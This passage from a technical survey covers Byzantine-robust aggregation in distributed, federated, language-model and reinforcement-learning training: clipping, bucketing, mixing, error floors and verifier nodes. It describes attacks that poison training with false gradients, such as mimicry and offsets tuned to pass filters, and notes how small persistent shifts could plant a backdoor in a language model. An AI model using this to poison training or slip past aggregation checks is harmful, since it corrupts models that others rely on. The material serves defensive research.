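where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\theta = 0.9$, the newest gradient counts for a tenth of the average, and older ones count for less and less.

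Suppose the true gradient hardly changes for a while, and the noise in one honest gradient has a standard deviation of 1. The noise is independent from round to round, so the running average cancels much of it but leaves a constant false shift intact. The variance of the average settles at $(1-\theta)/(1+\theta)$. The next table shows the effect, again with a fifth of the workers Byzantine.

| $\theta$ | Standard deviation of honest reports | Distance of a constant false shift of 1, in standard deviations | Largest shift attackers can cause in the median |
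|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 14 | 0.02 |

Without momentum, a false shift of 1 did not stand out, but with $\theta = 0.9$ it lies far outside the spread among honest workers. The attackers can still hide by sending smaller shifts, but these do less harm. The server can keep using the median or another robust rule and does not need to store anything about individual workers.

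A long memory has a cost, because the running average includes gradients from earlier parameters. If the parameters move quickly, those gradients are out of date. The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues therefore combines stronger momentum with smaller steps when there are more attackers. After $T$ rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1m + \alpha\right)},$$

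where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of a whole gradient. For 25 workers, the expression in brackets is 0.04 without attackers and 0.24 if five are Byzantine. Ignoring constants, training then takes six times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

This bound falls towards zero as training continues, whereas Yin and colleagues proved that an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt n$ is unavoidable. The results are compatible because Yin and colleagues fixed the number of data points per worker, while Karimireddy and colleagues assume that workers draw fresh data in every round, so the amount of data grows with the length of training. If workers reuse a fixed set of data, momentum averages away the noise from choosing random batches, but not the differences between workers' data sets.

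### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also found that the median, the geometric median and Krum can fail when nobody attacks. They trained a model on handwritten digits with 16 workers, each computing its gradient from a single image. Half of the images came from one class, a quarter from a second, and so on. Most reports in any round therefore came from the two most common classes, and rules that choose a value near the middle of the reports ignored the other eight classes. Accuracy with the median and the geometric median could not rise above 75%, the share of those two classes in the data, but the trimmed mean did not have this limit.

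Their own rule, *centred clipping*, limits the influence of unusual reports but never discards them:

1. The server starts from a guess $v$, normally its result from the previous round.
2. It computes the difference between each report and $v$, and shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius $\tau$ to length $\tau$.
3. It adds the average of these differences to $v$.

In symbols, for reports $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the new value is

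$$v + \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

Each Byzantine worker adds a vector of length at most $\tau/m$ to the result, so all of them together add at most $\alpha\tau$.

For example, suppose a server receives the five reports 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −100, and that its previous result is 1.0 and its radius is 0.5. The reports differ from the previous result by 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −101, and the server shortens the last difference to −0.5. The average difference is then −0.06, so the new result is 0.94, while the average of the four honest reports is 1.05. If the server repeats the step with the same reports, the result settles at 0.925, so the false report still has a limited effect. Repetition is more useful when the first guess is poor.

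The server's computation grows in proportion to $md$, as it does for the plain mean. Karimireddy and colleagues add that a single clipping step, unlike a median, is compatible with secure aggregation, although the system must still ensure that each hidden report has been clipped.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and a deeper network. Five workers were Byzantine in most runs, and 11 in the runs with Xie and colleagues' reversed vectors. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all the experiments, and performed almost as well as training without attackers even under the attacks of Baruch and colleagues and Xie and colleagues. The theorem is much weaker than these results, because it covers centred clipping only if at most 10% of the workers are Byzantine, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000, which they did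 not try to reduce.

Momentum also requires the same workers to report repeatedly. In a federated system with millions of phones, a phone may take part in very few rounds, so its running average covers few gradients. Malinovskii's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), instead applies clipping to differences between gradients and proves that this gives Byzantine robustness even when only some workers take part in each round.

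### How many attackers are realistic?

In the experiments above, between 5% and 48% of the workers attacked. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that production federated learning systems have far fewer compromised clients than this, and that simple defences are enough to protect them.

Controlling a large enough share of the workers is harder in a system with millions of phones. Fang and colleagues' attacks became effective once 10% to 15% of the workers were Byzantine, and 10% of a million phones is 100,000. In the example without momentum, reducing the Byzantine share to 0.1% lowers the largest shift of the median from 0.32 standard deviations to about 0.001.

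Fang and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that the threat was larger, because an attacker can add many fake devices to the system instead of breaking into real phones. How easy this is depends on who may join. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification, which would make fake devices much harder to add.

The number of attackers needed also depends on their goal, since leaving a faint trace in a model takes fewer workers than ruining its accuracy. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) studies a case with the roles reversed. Some clients hide a statistical mark in their updates to a language model so that they can later prove someone used their data, and the server tries to remove the mark with a robust aggregation rule.

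The watermarking method keeps each marked update close to the ordinary ones but shifts it in the same direction every round, so the mark builds up. When 3.3% of the data carried the mark, a test on the finished model gave a p-value of 0.018, so a result at least this strong would occur by chance in about one in 55 unmarked models. With 13.3%, the p-value was about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. The 3.3% result is fairly weak evidence of a mark, and a watermark does no damage, but a backdoor could exploit the same accumulation of small, consistent changes.

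The argument from small numbers is least convincing for training runs that anyone can join. These runs have hundreds of contributors rather than millions, and in a run with 330 contributors, 33 machines make up 10% of the total.

### Untrusted contributors in language-model training

Robust aggregation is hard to apply to large language models. Huang and colleagues note that finding the direction of largest spread, as filtering does, takes too much computation for a whole language model, so several such rules cannot achieve their guarantees in practice. Recent open training systems instead put much of their effort into checking contributors or their work.

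Covenant-72B, a March 2026 training run on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), checks the contributions themselves with Gauntlet, the validator that Lidin and colleagues used to test whether updates lower the loss. Gauntlet also assigns each participant a portion of the training data and compares how much their update improves the model on that portion and on other data. If the update helps more with the other data, the participant gets a negative score. This discourages participants from copying someone else's update.

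Gauntlet also keeps a ranking of participants over time, a form of memory that the older aggregation rules lack. The ranking helps decide whose updates count in each round. The system then rescales the selected updates and takes a plain average. Rescaling limits an update's length but does not change its direction, so a small, persistent bias could pass this step, and the loss tests and the ranking would have to catch it. Fake participants are expensive because each one needs at least eight Nvidia B200 processors.

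Pluralis-8B, from July 2026, is the 40-day run with 330 contributor nodes that *Agora* describes. Its Authorizer component verified each machine's software package before admitting the machine. This check can exclude altered software at the start, but does not by itself examine the numbers a machine sends later. The run split the model's layers into seven consecutive stages, and each machine held only one. Machines with the same stage kept their parameters in agreement by occasionally averaging a small part of them. The run had 669 arrivals and 607 departures, so many machines had only a short history by which to judge them.

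A median cannot protect training when a model is split into stages across machines, because no server combines several estimates of the same update. Each machine sends the results of its layers, called activations, to the next stage, and sends gradients to the previous stage during the backward pass. The receiving machine uses these messages directly in its own computation. The error from a false activation can also grow as it passes through later stages, and honest machines there may then appear to be at fault.

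Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, address this by placing trusted verifier nodes between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it, and compares every new message with that average using several distance measures. It sets the thresholds from the variation among messages it accepted earlier. Like Agora, SENTINEL comes from the company Pluralis Research.

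A machine that exceeds a threshold by a factor of 100 is removed immediately. Smaller violations count towards a limit of five, and 100 clean steps in a row take one violation off the count. When a verifier flags a machine, it notifies the verifiers further along so that they do not flag honest machines for the same error. In the backward pass, the verifier sends the stored average gradient in place of the suspect one, and training continues.

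Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with up to 176 workers, and tested attacks that included one based on Baruch and colleagues' method. Detection generally achieved an F1 score above 90%, which requires the verifiers to catch most attackers and accuse few honest machines. Weak attacks sometimes escaped detection, but they raised the model's loss less. The method requires more trust than the median does, because the verifiers and the machines that hold the first and last stages must be honest, and training must begin with a warm-up period in which every worker is honest.

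## When honest workers hold different data: error floors and breakdown points, 2019 to 2026

The guarantees so far assume that all honest workers draw their data from one distribution. Their gradients then scatter around the same true gradient, and more data per worker brings them closer together. In practice, honest workers often draw from different distributions. If one phone holds messages in Portuguese and another holds messages in Polish, their gradients differ no matter how many messages each has. An honest worker with unusual data then looks like an attacker, and a rule that ignores outlying gradients may ignore that worker too.

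When honest workers' data come from different distributions, the server tries to minimise $F_H(w)$, the average of the honest workers' losses. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and five honest workers have the losses $\frac12(w - z_i)^2$, where $z_i$ is 0 for three of them and 10 for the other two. The average loss is lowest at $w = 4$. The gradients are $w$ for three workers and $w - 10$ for two, so the median is always $w$. Training with the median therefore ends at 0, and the two minority workers have no influence on the result even though no worker is attacking.

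Formal work on this problem began in 2019 with RSA, a version of SGD with an added penalty. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that RSA's analysis needs strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed how badly the standard robust rules can fail when honest workers hold different data. They trained a network on handwritten digits with 20 honest workers who held different digits, and made each successive digit rarer. The plain mean reached 98.8% accuracy, but the median reached only 80.4% because it learned little beyond the two or three most common digits. When every worker had the same mix of digits, the median reached 97.7%. Larger batches would not have helped, because the workers would still have held different digits.

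They also designed an attack for this setting, called *mimic*, in which all Byzantine workers copy the reports of one honest worker. The server cannot tell the copies from the original, so it gives too much weight to the copied worker's data. With five of 25 workers Byzantine, the attack hardly affected the rules when all workers had similar data. When their data differed, accuracy fell to 64.3% for the median and 37.3% for Krum.

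### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a remedy, and Zhu and colleagues later combined it with filtering. In each round, the server shuffles the workers' vectors, averages them in buckets of $s$, and applies a robust rule to the bucket averages.

Suppose 11 honest workers report +1 and 10 report −1. Their average is close to 0, but the median is +1. If the reports are randomly paired into buckets, about half the buckets contain one report of each kind and average 0, so the median of the bucket averages is usually 0. The 2017 geometric-median method used fixed groups, whereas bucketing reshuffles the workers every round so that no worker is always in an ignored group.

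The table shows test accuracy in per cent when workers held different digits, with and without buckets of two.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

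The mean does best under this attack because a copied report is never extreme. Centred clipping does almost as well, probably because it shortens unusual reports instead of discarding them.

Bucketing adds almost no computation and divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by the bucket size $s$, but one Byzantine worker can corrupt a whole bucket. In the worst case, every Byzantine worker lands in a different bucket, so with 20 workers in pairs, five Byzantine workers corrupt five of the ten buckets. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore notes that buckets of two can lower a rule's *breakdown point*, the Byzantine fraction above which it guarantees nothing, from 0.5 to 0.25.

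### The limit on any aggregation rule

*Fixing by Mixing* introduced a common measure for comparing rules. A rule is *$(b, \kappa)$-robust* if, for every possible honest set $H$ of $m - b$ workers, the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the honest vectors' spread (their mean squared distance from that average). The smallest $\kappa$ for which a rule meets this condition is the $\kappa^\star$ that Bareilles and colleagues bounded for Krum and MultiKrum.

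The condition must hold for every possible $H$, because the server does not know who is honest, and this limits how small $\kappa$ can be. Suppose eight of ten workers report 0, two report 1, and $b = 2$. If the eight are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so the rule must output exactly 0. But the honest workers might instead be the two who reported 1 and six of those who reported 0. Their average is then 0.25 and their spread is 0.1875. The output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, which is a third of the spread, so $\kappa$ cannot be below 1/3. The same argument for any $m$ and $b$ gives

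$$\kappa \ge \frac{b}{m - 2b}.$$

When few workers are Byzantine, this limit is close to zero. The trimmed mean's $\kappa$ also approaches zero, but $\kappa$ for Krum, the median and the geometric median does not, because their outputs can be far from the honest workers' average even without an attack.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* brings these rules closer to the limit with a different preparatory step, *nearest-neighbour mixing*:

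1. For each worker's vector, the server finds the $m - b$ vectors nearest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of those $m - b$ vectors.
3. It applies a robust rule to the $m$ new vectors.

For the five workers whose $z_i$ are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, a server that allows for one Byzantine worker replaces each gradient with the average of four neighbours. The gradients $w$ become $w - 2.5$, because each average includes one worker from the minority. The gradients $w - 10$ become $w - 5$. Training with the median then ends at 2.5 instead of 0, closer to the target of 4.

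The step is deterministic, so its guarantee does not depend on a favorable random shuffle. It requires more computation than bucketing because the server must compare every pair of vectors, which means about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 workers. The computation grows as $m^2 d$, as it does for Krum.

If a rule is $(b, \kappa)$-robust, mixing before applying it gives a combined rule whose coefficient is at most $8b(\kappa + 1)/(m - b)$. The following table gives the proven upper bounds on $\kappa$ for 100 workers.

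| Rule | 1 Byzantine | 1 Byzantine, mixing | 10 Byzantine | 10 Byzantine, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.06 | 0.57 | 6.75 | 6.89 |
| Median or geometric median | 4.08 | 0.41 | 5.06 | 5.39 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Mixing improves the bounds for Krum and the medians about tenfold with one Byzantine worker, but not at all with ten. Wang and colleagues give the condition for an improvement as $\alpha < \kappa/(8 + 9\kappa)$, and the right-hand side is always below one ninth.

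In practice, mixing helps well beyond that point. *Fixing by Mixing* tested it on handwritten digits, with four of 17 workers Byzantine and the data split very unevenly among workers. The table shows each rule's accuracy, in per cent, under the most damaging of five attacks. Without attackers, the mean reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
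| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Bucketing helped the geometric median against the mimic attack but made its worst case worse. Mixing improved the trimmed mean more than any other rule except Krum and the median, even though it worsens the trimmed mean's theoretical bound. The bounds are evidently too loose to rank these combinations. Even the best combination lost 19 points to the attackers, so the next question is how much of such a loss is avoidable.

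### Two kinds of disagreement between honest workers

Error floors and breakdown points depend on how much the honest workers' data differ, which researchers call *heterogeneity*. Early theorems assumed a constant limit $G^2$ on the spread of the honest gradients. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption fails even for linear regression with one parameter. If one worker holds the data point $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and another holds $x = 0$, $y = 1$, their gradients under the loss $\frac12(wx - y)^2$ are $w$ and 0. The spread is $w^2/4$, which has no upper limit as $w$ varies.

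They instead used a condition from ordinary federated learning, *$(G, B)$-gradient dissimilarity*. It requires that, for all parameters $w$,

$$\frac{1}{m-b}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2.$$

The constant part, $G$, limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, which happens when workers have different best parameters. The other part, $B$, allows the disagreement to grow with the average gradient, for example when some workers' losses are steeper than others'. The regression example satisfies the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$, because the average gradient is $w/2$ and its square equals the spread.

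### Why the breakdown point falls below one half

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once the Byzantine fraction reaches

$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

The breakdown point is the usual $1/2$ when $B = 0$, $1/3$ when $B = 1$, and $1/6$ when $B = 2$.

Some honest workers may have losses that barely change from one model to another. Suppose $m - 2b$ workers have flat losses, so their gradients are zero everywhere. Another $b$ workers have losses with a minimum at 0, and the last $b$ have equally steep losses with a minimum at a distant point $z$. One of these two groups of $b$ is Byzantine and behaves as honest workers with such data would. The right answer is the honest group's minimum. The server receives the same reports whichever group is honest, so in one of the two cases its answer is wrong by at least half the distance from 0 to $z$.

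The condition on $G$ and $B$ limits when this can happen. In either case, $b$ honest workers have some gradient $g$ and the other $m - 2b$ have gradient zero. Dividing their spread by the squared length of their average gives $(m - 2b)/b$. The condition permits this ratio if $B^2 \ge (m - 2b)/b$, or equivalently $b/m \ge 1/(2 + B^2)$. The possible error is then unbounded, because the distance to $z$ can be arbitrarily large. The published proof uses nearly flat losses but follows the same idea.

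Allouah and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model on handwritten digits with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median, all with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2 = 2$. The experiment does not rule out that another algorithm would have worked, but it fits the theorem much better than it fits the older limit of one half.

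### The error floor

Below the breakdown point, training works, but an error remains that no number of rounds removes. With a $(b, \kappa)$-robust rule, the squared error of the server's gradient is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest gradients, so at most $\kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2 \|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2$. A step of size $1/L$, where $L$ is the greatest curvature of the loss, is sure to lower the loss as long as this error is smaller than the squared length of the gradient itself. Progress is therefore certain until

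$$\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 = \frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}.$$

Allouah and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient over a training run approaches this floor or a lower value if $\kappa B^2 < 1$. With the best possible coefficient, $\kappa = b/(m - 2b)$, this condition becomes $b/m < 1/(2 + B^2)$. They also proved that every algorithm has a floor at least a quarter as high on some problem.

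For ten workers with $G = B = 1$, the best possible coefficient gives these floors:

| Byzantine workers | Best possible $\kappa$ | $\kappa B^2$ | Floor on the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | no guarantee |

The third Byzantine worker raises the floor sixfold, and the fourth removes the guarantee, although six of the ten workers are still honest.

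Actual rules have larger coefficients. The proven bound for the trimmed mean with one Byzantine worker is 0.84, which gives a floor of 5.4 instead of 0.14. Gaucher and colleagues proved a better bound, $2b/(m - 3b)$, for a rule closely related to centred clipping. This bound gives a floor of 0.4 with one Byzantine worker, but with two, $\kappa B^2$ equals 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

When honest reports are widely spread, a server that uses clipping must choose a large radius, and a false report, however distant, still pulls the result with that full radius. Wang and colleagues propose ignoring any report beyond the radius. For the reports 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −100, clipping with a radius of 0.5 settles at 0.925, while their rule, with the same start and radius, settles at 1.05, the honest average. The choice of radius matters more under their rule, because a radius that is too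 small excludes honest workers with unusual data. In their theorem, the radius depends on the spread of the honest reports, which the server has to estimate.

### When the floor disappears

The floor is zero if $G = 0$. Karimireddy and colleagues pointed out that this can happen in *overparameterised* models, which have enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data perfectly, because all honest gradients then vanish at the same parameters. As training approaches that point, the honest gradients become more alike, so attackers can deviate less without standing out. The researchers proved that training then converges to a point where the gradient is zero, if $B$ and the Byzantine fraction are small enough. A perfect fit is impossible when honest workers' data conflict, for example when two people complete the same phrase differently and the model's only input is that phrase.

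Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, calculated the two kinds of disagreement for regression instead of assuming limits on them. In linear regression with fresh data every round, the quantity corresponding to $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of data points each worker uses per round. Large enough batches therefore satisfy the requirement $\kappa B^2 < 1$. The quantity corresponding to $G^2$ does not vanish, because it includes the differences between the workers' true parameters.

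Their result depends on the strong assumption that all honest workers' inputs have the same covariance. In linear regression, this covariance determines how steeply a worker's loss curves. The assumption therefore excludes both the mixture of steep and flat losses behind the lower breakdown point and the regression example with $x = 1$ and $x = 0$. Larger batches remove the disagreement that comes from small samples, but not the disagreement that comes from workers having different kinds of inputs.

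### Noise from small batches

The floor above applies when workers compute gradients on all their data. With small random batches, the noise makes honest reports differ even more. Ruan and colleagues analysed both effects together in April 2026. If the noise in an honest gradient has variance $\sigma^2$, the floor without momentum is of order

$$\frac{\kappa\,(G^2 + \sigma^2)}{1 - \kappa B^2}.$$

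Momentum averages out the noise, which removes $\sigma^2$ from this expression but leaves $G^2$. For ten workers, two of them Byzantine, with $G = B = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 4$ and the best possible $\kappa$, the floor is 2.5 without momentum and 0.5 with it, ignoring constants.

They proved that the part of the error due to $G^2$ is unavoidable in general, as is the part due to $\sigma^2$ when training without momentum. For every $\kappa$ with $\kappa B^2 < 1$, there are a learning problem and a $(b, \kappa)$-robust rule for which training with momentum leaves an error of at least order $\kappa G^2/(1 - \kappa B^2)$. They proved a similar result for the noise. Allouah and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, but it matches the upper bound only if $\kappa$ is close to its limit. The newer bound matches for any $\kappa$, but only for the worst rule with that coefficient, so a particular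 rule may do better.

Their experiments separated the two effects by training on handwritten digits with 17 workers and no attackers. When the workers held very different data and used batches of 64 images, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules still did worse than the plain mean. When the workers held similar data and used one image at a time, the robust rules did much worse than the mean without momentum and about as well with it. With four attackers, very different data and single-image batches, momentum helped under all three attacks, but a gap remained.

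### Guessing the number of Byzantine workers

Like the trimmed mean, nearest-neighbour mixing depends on the number of Byzantine workers, $b$, which in practice the server has to guess. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) studied what happens when this guess, $\hat b$, is wrong.

If the guess is too low, false values can survive the trimming and training can diverge. If it is too high, training still converges, but the best floor that the server can guarantee on the squared gradient is of order

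$$\frac{\hat b\, G^2}{m - b - \hat b}.$$

With 16 workers, four of them Byzantine, this expression is $0.5G^2$ for the correct guess of four and $1.4G^2$ for a guess of seven. When no workers are Byzantine, a guess of seven still gives $0.78G^2$, because a server that prepares for seven attackers must be able to disregard seven workers, even if all of them are honest.

The experiment tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers. The Byzantine workers sent random noise, which is a crude attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

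| Guess | No Byzantine workers, very different data | No Byzantine workers, similar data | 4 Byzantine, very different data | 4 Byzantine, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Overestimating the number of attackers lowers accuracy only slightly when workers hold similar data, but when their data are very different, preparing for seven attackers who do not exist lowers it by 22 points. Underestimating the number by one is worse, leaving accuracy close to the 10% expected from random answers.

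The median has the same problem, even though it needs no guess about the number of attackers. With 16 values, it equals a trimmed mean that drops seven from each end and averages the middle two. The last row therefore also shows the drawback of using the median, which always trims enough values for the largest possible number of attackers, even when there are none.

### Byzantine errors as inexact gradients

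In February 2026, Gaucher and colleagues showed that much of this theory follows from older work on optimisation with *inexact gradients*. In that setting, an algorithm receives an approximate gradient whose squared error is at most a constant plus a multiple of the true gradient's squared length. A $(b, \kappa)$-robust rule supplies such a gradient, with constant $\kappa G^2$ and multiplier $\kappa B^2$. Existing theorems about inexact gradient descent then give the optimal order of the error floor, without any new argument about Byzantine workers.

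The connection also allows faster methods. For strongly convex losses, ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to $L/\lambda$, the ratio of the greatest to the least curvature. *Accelerated* methods, which use earlier steps to choose the next one, need a number proportional to the square root of this ratio. Gaucher and colleagues proved that an accelerated method can reach an error floor of the same order as that of ordinary robust gradient descent.

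The accelerated method is faster than gradient descent but less robust. It requires $\kappa B^2$ to be below about $\sqrt{\lambda/L}$, instead of below 1. If $L/\lambda = 100$, it needs about 10 rounds where gradient descent needs 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the worst heterogeneity that such losses allow, it tolerates about 0.1% Byzantine workers instead of 1%.

They also found a way to save rounds when the server has a substitute for the honest average loss, such as the loss of one worker it trusts. In each round, the server corrects the substitute's gradient to match the robust aggregate, then minimises the corrected substitute. The number of rounds then depends on the difference in curvature between the substitute and the honest average loss, which may be far smaller than $L$. In tests on handwritten digits, this method was much faster than gradient descent and about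 as robust, while the accelerated methods failed at lower Byzantine fractions.

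## Robust aggregation in reinforcement learning: Byzantine agents during training, 2021 to 2026

Unlike in the settings discussed so far, a Byzantine agent in reinforcement learning can damage the honest agents' data as well as the model, because agents collect data by following the policy they are training. For example, if false reports teach a fleet of delivery robots to avoid a corridor, the honest robots stop entering it and no longer collect the data that would correct the mistake.

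Robust aggregation enters reinforcement learning mainly through the *policy gradient*. A policy with parameters $\theta$ produces trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and each trajectory $\tau$ earns a total reward $R(\tau)$. The gradient of the expected reward $J(\theta)$ is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p(\tau \mid \theta)\right],$$

where $p(\tau \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the policy. A step along this gradient makes trajectories with high rewards more likely. An agent can estimate it by averaging over trajectories it has just collected, and send the resulting vector to a server as a worker would.

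In *federated reinforcement learning*, each agent acts in its own copy of the same environment. Several hospitals, for example, might train one treatment policy without sharing patient records. The honest agents all estimate the same gradient, so the server can compare their reports. Because the copies are separate, a Byzantine agent can corrupt the shared policy but cannot interfere with another agent's environment.

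### Filtering policy gradients

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, gave the first convergence guarantee for this setting. They assumed that the estimate from a single trajectory never differs from the true gradient by more than a known distance $\sigma$. Any two honest reports are then at most $2\sigma$ apart, and the server can filter the reports as follows:

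1. Each honest agent follows the current policy for $B$ trajectories and sends its average gradient estimate.
2. The server finds the reports that lie within $2\sigma$ of more than half of all reports. Among these, it picks the one nearest to their mean.
3. It keeps every report within $2\sigma$ of the one it picked, and averages them.

This filter never removes an honest report, and any false report it keeps is at most $3\sigma$ from the true gradient. The server first tries a smaller radius, which shrinks as $B$ grows, and returns to $2\sigma$ if too few reports remain. With ten agents and 100 trajectories each, the smaller radius is about $0.96\sigma$.

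The server then takes several steps before it contacts the agents again. Each step changes the policy, so the agents' gradients become out of date. The server collects a few trajectories of its own to estimate how the gradient has changed. It weights each trajectory by its probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the new one, so a trajectory that has become twice as likely counts half as much. The server therefore needs its own copy of the environment, and thus a source of data it can trust, which most supervised learning theory does not allow.

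After enough rounds, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most of order

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{B} + \frac{1}{mB}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms. The two terms are the squares of Yin and colleagues' Byzantine and sampling terms, with trajectories in place of data points. To bring the expected squared length down to $\epsilon$, each agent needs a number of trajectories of order

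$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{m^{2/3}} + \alpha^{4/3}\right).$$

With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, the expression in brackets is 0.42, compared with 1 for an agent learning alone. Adding agents while keeping the Byzantine fraction at 30% cannot reduce it below 0.20.

In the experiments, three of ten agents sent random vectors, acted randomly, or sent their gradients reversed and multiplied by 2.5. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, unprotected averaging did worse under each attack than a single agent learning alone, whereas the filtered version did about as well as ten honest agents. Fan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the filter and sent their estimate of the gradient plus an offset of about $3\sigma$, which slowed learning only slightly. The attackers chose the offset to pass the filter, not to oppose the true gradient, so a more harmful attack may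 exist.

Training can also satisfy the guarantee while the policy remains useless, because an agent that almost never reaches a reward has a gradient close to zero.

### Estimating the value of each action

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, obtained guarantees about the reward itself. They considered problems with few enough states and actions for the server to estimate the value of every action in every state separately. Agents report an average outcome for each state and action, and how many times they tried it. These counts differ between agents, and a Byzantine agent can lie about its own.

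Their aggregation rule, Weighted-Clique, has three steps:

1. The server reduces the $2\alpha m$ largest sample sizes to the size of the next largest.
2. It draws a confidence interval around each agent's average and finds the largest set of intervals that share a common point.
3. It averages the reports in this set, weighted by the reduced sample sizes.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and four honest agents report averages of 0.50, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.60 from 100 trials each. A Byzantine agent reports 0.61 and claims a million trials. If the server allows for one Byzantine agent, it reduces that count to 100. With a permitted failure probability of 5%, each confidence interval extends 0.16 to either side, so all five overlap and the result is 0.54, compared with an honest average of 0.525. Without the reduced count, the result would be 0.61. If the Byzantine agent reported 0.95 instead,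 its interval would not overlap the others, and its report would fall outside the common set.

An honest agent with a million trials loses the benefit of its extra data in the same way, and Chen and colleagues proved that this loss is unavoidable. When all agents have the same sample size, the rule has the same error rate as Yin and colleagues' methods, up to logarithmic factors.

In the online version, the server computes a policy from these estimates and all honest agents follow it. The server adds a bonus to the value of actions it knows little about, so the agents keep trying them. It sets the size of the bonus from the robust rule's error bound, which accounts for uncertainty caused by attackers as well as by lack of data. The bonus addresses the problem of the avoided corridor. An agent requests a new policy only when its number of visits to some state and action at a given time step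 has doubled. The server limits the number of requests per agent so that Byzantine agents cannot force endless updates.

The theorem bounds the *regret*, the total reward that the honest agents lose over $K$ episodes by not following the best policy from the start. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, it is at most of order

$$(1 + \alpha\sqrt m)\,H^2 S\sqrt{A\,m\,K},$$

ignoring logarithms, if slightly less than a third of the agents are Byzantine. Dividing by $mK$ gives an average loss per agent and episode proportional to $1/\sqrt{mK} + \alpha/\sqrt K$, which again has the form of Yin and colleagues' rate. With 100 agents, ten attackers double the bound and 30 quadruple it.

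The offline version learns from existing records, so the server cannot test a promising action. It therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead of adding a bonus. For each state and action that matters, at least $2\alpha m + 1$ agents must have data. With 100 hospitals, ten of them Byzantine, at least 21 must have tried a treatment on similar patients before the server can estimate its value. Chen and colleagues left open how to extend both methods to problems that need a neural network instead of a table.

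### Policy gradients without a server

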